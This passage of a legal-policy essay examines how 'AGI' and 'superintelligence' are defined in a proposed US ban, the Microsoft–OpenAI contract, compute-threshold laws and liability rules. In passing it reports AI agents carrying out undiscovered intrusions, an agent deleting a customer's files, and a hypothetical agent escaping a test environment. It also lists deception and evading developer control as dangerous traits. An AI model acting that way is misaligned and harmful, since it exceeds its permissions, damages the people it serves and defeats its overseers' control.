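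The first version of the comparison with people describes what most researchers call AGI. Any system that met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI would have been illegal, even if it only matched a well-educated adult. The sponsors may not have intended this. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence".

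The first version might also have covered systems already in use. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A prosecutor could argue that those two abilities alone cover a broad range of tasks, and a defence lawyer could point to GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories.

The wording about easy modification would leave GPT-6 Astra more exposed, because its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose to nearly 100% with an adapter that any paying developer can use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could have used his remark as evidence that OpenAI had just released an illegal product.

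The version of 23 September is narrower. Astra probably does not exceed people across most domains, but that depends on how one counts domains. Suppose one expert witness divides human cognition into ten domains and finds that a system beats people in four of them. Another expert splits those four into twelve and the other six into eight. The same system now beats people in twelve of twenty domains, a majority. The definition also doesn't specify whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best human in each domain.

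The danger test avoids these problems because it concerns what a system could do to people, regardless of how general the system is. It could cover a system that designs deadly viruses and is useless at everything else. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so experts would have to infer this from its lesser abilities.

According to Roll Call, the bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A broad reading would cover a lot of existing software. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and Matthias's self-adjusting lift modified its own functions. Courts would probably look for a narrower reading, but developers of such software shouldn't have to rely on that.

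This breadth matters more in a law with prison terms than in most others, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down on this ground a rule that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury.

Courts also usually require a defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors had to show that a man with an unregistered machine gun knew it could fire automatically. An AI developer could know every test result and still not know whether its system exceeded people in "most domains", because that depends on how a court counts domains.

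The same vague terms do less harm when they carry smaller legal consequences. A 2025 bill from Senator Hawley also covers systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, but Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a programme to assess such systems, so a borderline case would mainly lead to more testing. Another bill, summarised on BillTrack50, uses "artificial general intelligence" only to set up a committee at the Pentagon, and nobody would face prison if that committee studied the wrong systems.

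### Why the sponsors want a broad ban

Sanders and Casar mainly argue that the companies are already losing control of their systems. They cite the intrusions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. They also point out that all three companies had promised to stop or delay work if their technology outgrew its safeguards. The sponsors believe none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

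If superintelligence could disempower humanity, a ban that applied only once a system was clearly superintelligent would come too late. A broad definition stops developers earlier. The wording on easy modification would also have prevented a developer from building a system just below the threshold that customers could then modify to cross it. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some people in the industry support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, whose statement is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

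Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, replied that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and cost savings (ITIF 2026). Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. But Castro's objection has some force against the wording of 3 September, which would ban a system that matched good doctors, chemists and programmers, even though such a system would be very useful. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to act on superintelligence, but he did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

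The sponsors make a good argument for catching systems early, but it doesn't show that the crime should be defined broadly too. The bill already requires developers to submit plans to the new department before starting work and to get its approval before releasing a system to the public. Congress could apply these requirements broadly and reserve prison for people who knowingly build without approval or hide test results. Developers would still have to know which systems needed approval, but they could ask the department before starting work.

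The bill's prospects have improved since September, when Republicans controlled Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November. The sponsors would still have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known contract to rely on the term AGI was between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI as OpenAI's charter defined it. The clause was meant to keep one investor from controlling a uniquely powerful technology, but it also let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that it had reached AGI.

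The companies later agreed on the $100 billion profit test that Hanna and Bender mention. This test was much more precise because accountants can measure profit, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from adverts beside a mediocre chatbot, while a much more capable system that was never released would earn nothing.

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal depended on the panel:

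| Right | How long it lasted under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI |

The panel prevented OpenAI from deciding for itself whether it had achieved AGI, a question in which it had a stake. But independent experts can also disagree about AGI in good faith, and the announcement didn't specify which definition they should use. If they had chosen the charter's definition, they would have had to decide whether to measure "most" work in hours or wages.

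In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again and removed much of this uncertainty. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress its technology makes. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. When Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that September, neither company had a reason under the published terms to convene a panel, though the same claim could have started a dispute over billions of dollars under the October 2025 terms.

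The companies had seen far more of OpenAI's test results than any court is likely to see, yet they chose to rely on dates and a cap. They may have had other reasons for the change, such as wanting predictable payments.

### Laws that use numbers instead

Legislators can avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" by setting thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The main advantage of these thresholds is that developers can estimate the amount of computation before training starts.

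A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. Three invented models show how it works:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Over the EU threshold? | Over California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Medium | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
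| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Two people with the same figures will nearly always agree on the result, but the result may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. If the small model learns by imitating the large one's answers, it could pick up many of the same skills while staying below both thresholds. Better software, such as the adapter that raised Astra's score, also has no effect on training compute.

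Thresholds also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, below California's threshold, and 6.25 × 10^24 in four, below the EU's as well. Meanwhile, Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 2023, so it exceeds the EU threshold although much smaller models now outperform it. The EU law allows for some of these mistakes, because a developer can argue that its model is not a systemic risk and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

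SB 53 adds a revenue test, so its most demanding rules, including the duty to publish a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This spares small firms some expensive paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up with $20 million in sales could train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's without facing these rules, while a supermarket chain with billions in sales would face them if it trained an enormous model to suggest recipes.

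Laws can also name specific capabilities, which are closer to what people worry about. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is expanding her FRONTIER Act to require audits that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop more AI while people do little of the work.

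A law that applies to AI systems with dangerous capabilities depends on somebody finding those capabilities, and a company that tested less would have fewer on record. The law therefore needs to require tests and specify who runs them. It can also cover too much, because even an ordinary chatbot can give some help with a weapon by explaining textbook chemistry.

Here is roughly how three real kinds of system would fare under the various rules:

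| Rule | Spam filter | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ban, as described on 3 September | Not covered | Probably not | Arguable |
| Ban, as described on 23 September | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not |
| EU compute threshold | Below | Above, on Epoch AI's estimate | Almost certainly above |
| California compute threshold | Below | Below | Probably above |

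A legislator could reduce the errors by combining the tests. For example, a compute threshold could determine who has to test a model, the results could determine which safeguards it needs, and the regulator could add models that the threshold missed.

### Which liability rules depend on the words

Hardly any liability rule depends on whether a system is AGI or superintelligent. The lettings agency would have to prove the same things against the storage company even if the AI agent that deleted its files were superintelligent. Negligence depends on the defendant's care, product liability on a defect, and a contract claim on what the parties promised.

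Official statements about who should answer for AI harms also mostly avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, whether the AI is a simple tool or a superintelligence. Fox News' *White House unveils its first national AI framework* quotes a proposal that states should not penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The proposed protection would depend on who broke the law, and it would offer little to a developer whose agent had acted without any third party.

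Regulatory definitions can still affect liability indirectly. In many American states, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness, but only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the Sanders–Casar bill passed and a banned system helped someone build a biological weapon, the victims could use the breach to establish carelessness. The lettings agency probably could not, because Congress would not have intended the ban to protect tenancy files.

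Breaking mandatory safety rules can also trigger the EU directive's presumption of a defect. More of these rules apply to models above the compute threshold of 10^25 calculations, so the threshold could indirectly make a victim's case easier to prove.

The words could also matter in contracts. Suppose the storage company's terms excluded losses caused by "super intelligence" without defining it. The company could cite Executive Order 14434 and argue that the phrase covers any AI, including an agent that tidies databases. The lettings agency could reply that most people take the word to mean something far more capable, and courts tend to read an unclear exclusion against the party that wrote it. The agency would probably win, but it might have to pay a lawyer. A company that wants to exclude losses caused by its AI agents should name AI agents in the exclusion.

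### Whether the label helps the maker or the victim

Calling a system superintelligent does not by itself give its developer a defence, even if no engineer can predict what something much cleverer than people will do. Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, it is enough that the developer could foresee the kind of harm, even if it could not foresee how the harm would happen. Similarly, a bank that hires a brilliant safe-breaker to test its vault can foresee an open safe without knowing how he will get in.

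The developer could argue instead that the system's own decision broke the chain of causation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI systems to children, a comparison that hardly fits a superintelligence. But an adult's free choice normally breaks the chain partly because the victim can hold that adult responsible. If the developer's argument succeeded and the superintelligence had no legal personality, the victim would have nobody to sue. In California, AB 316 bars the argument.

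Stressing that a system is unpredictable could also backfire on its developer. American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, if they create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer who insists that no amount of care could make its system predictable has conceded part of the victim's case. The victim might still lose, because the rule excludes activities in common use and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

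For victims, the label is most useful as evidence of what the maker knew, since a company's own statements can usually be used against it in an American court. However, "superintelligent" is a weak admission because it doesn't identify a kind of harm. If an executive calls a database agent superintelligent, that doesn't show the company knew the agent confuses similar accounts. Courts also tend to treat vague praise from sellers as puffery, or sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" would fit that definition well.

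A statement about a particular ability is much more damaging to a developer than a statement that its system is "superintelligent". Suppose a developer writes in an internal report that its agent can break into well-defended networks and has a 1% chance of escaping during a test and causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a careful company would spend $1 million on isolating the test if that removed at least a fifth of the risk. If the report described the agent only as "superintelligent", a jury couldn't use it to apply the Learned Hand formula, which requires a probability and an amount of harm.

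Grand claims can also make users more trusting. If a company sells its product as better than any human expert, it will struggle to argue that a customer was careless not to check the answers. The customer could also argue that the product was less safe than its advertising had led people to believe, which would help in states that judge a product's design by what ordinary consumers expect.

If Trump succeeds in making companies say "super intelligence", a company's use of the term will become even weaker evidence about its product. A company that writes "SI" in a filing because the SEC requires it has admitted nothing about the product, which could be something as simple as a spam filter. Victims' lawyers would do better to ask for the company's test results.
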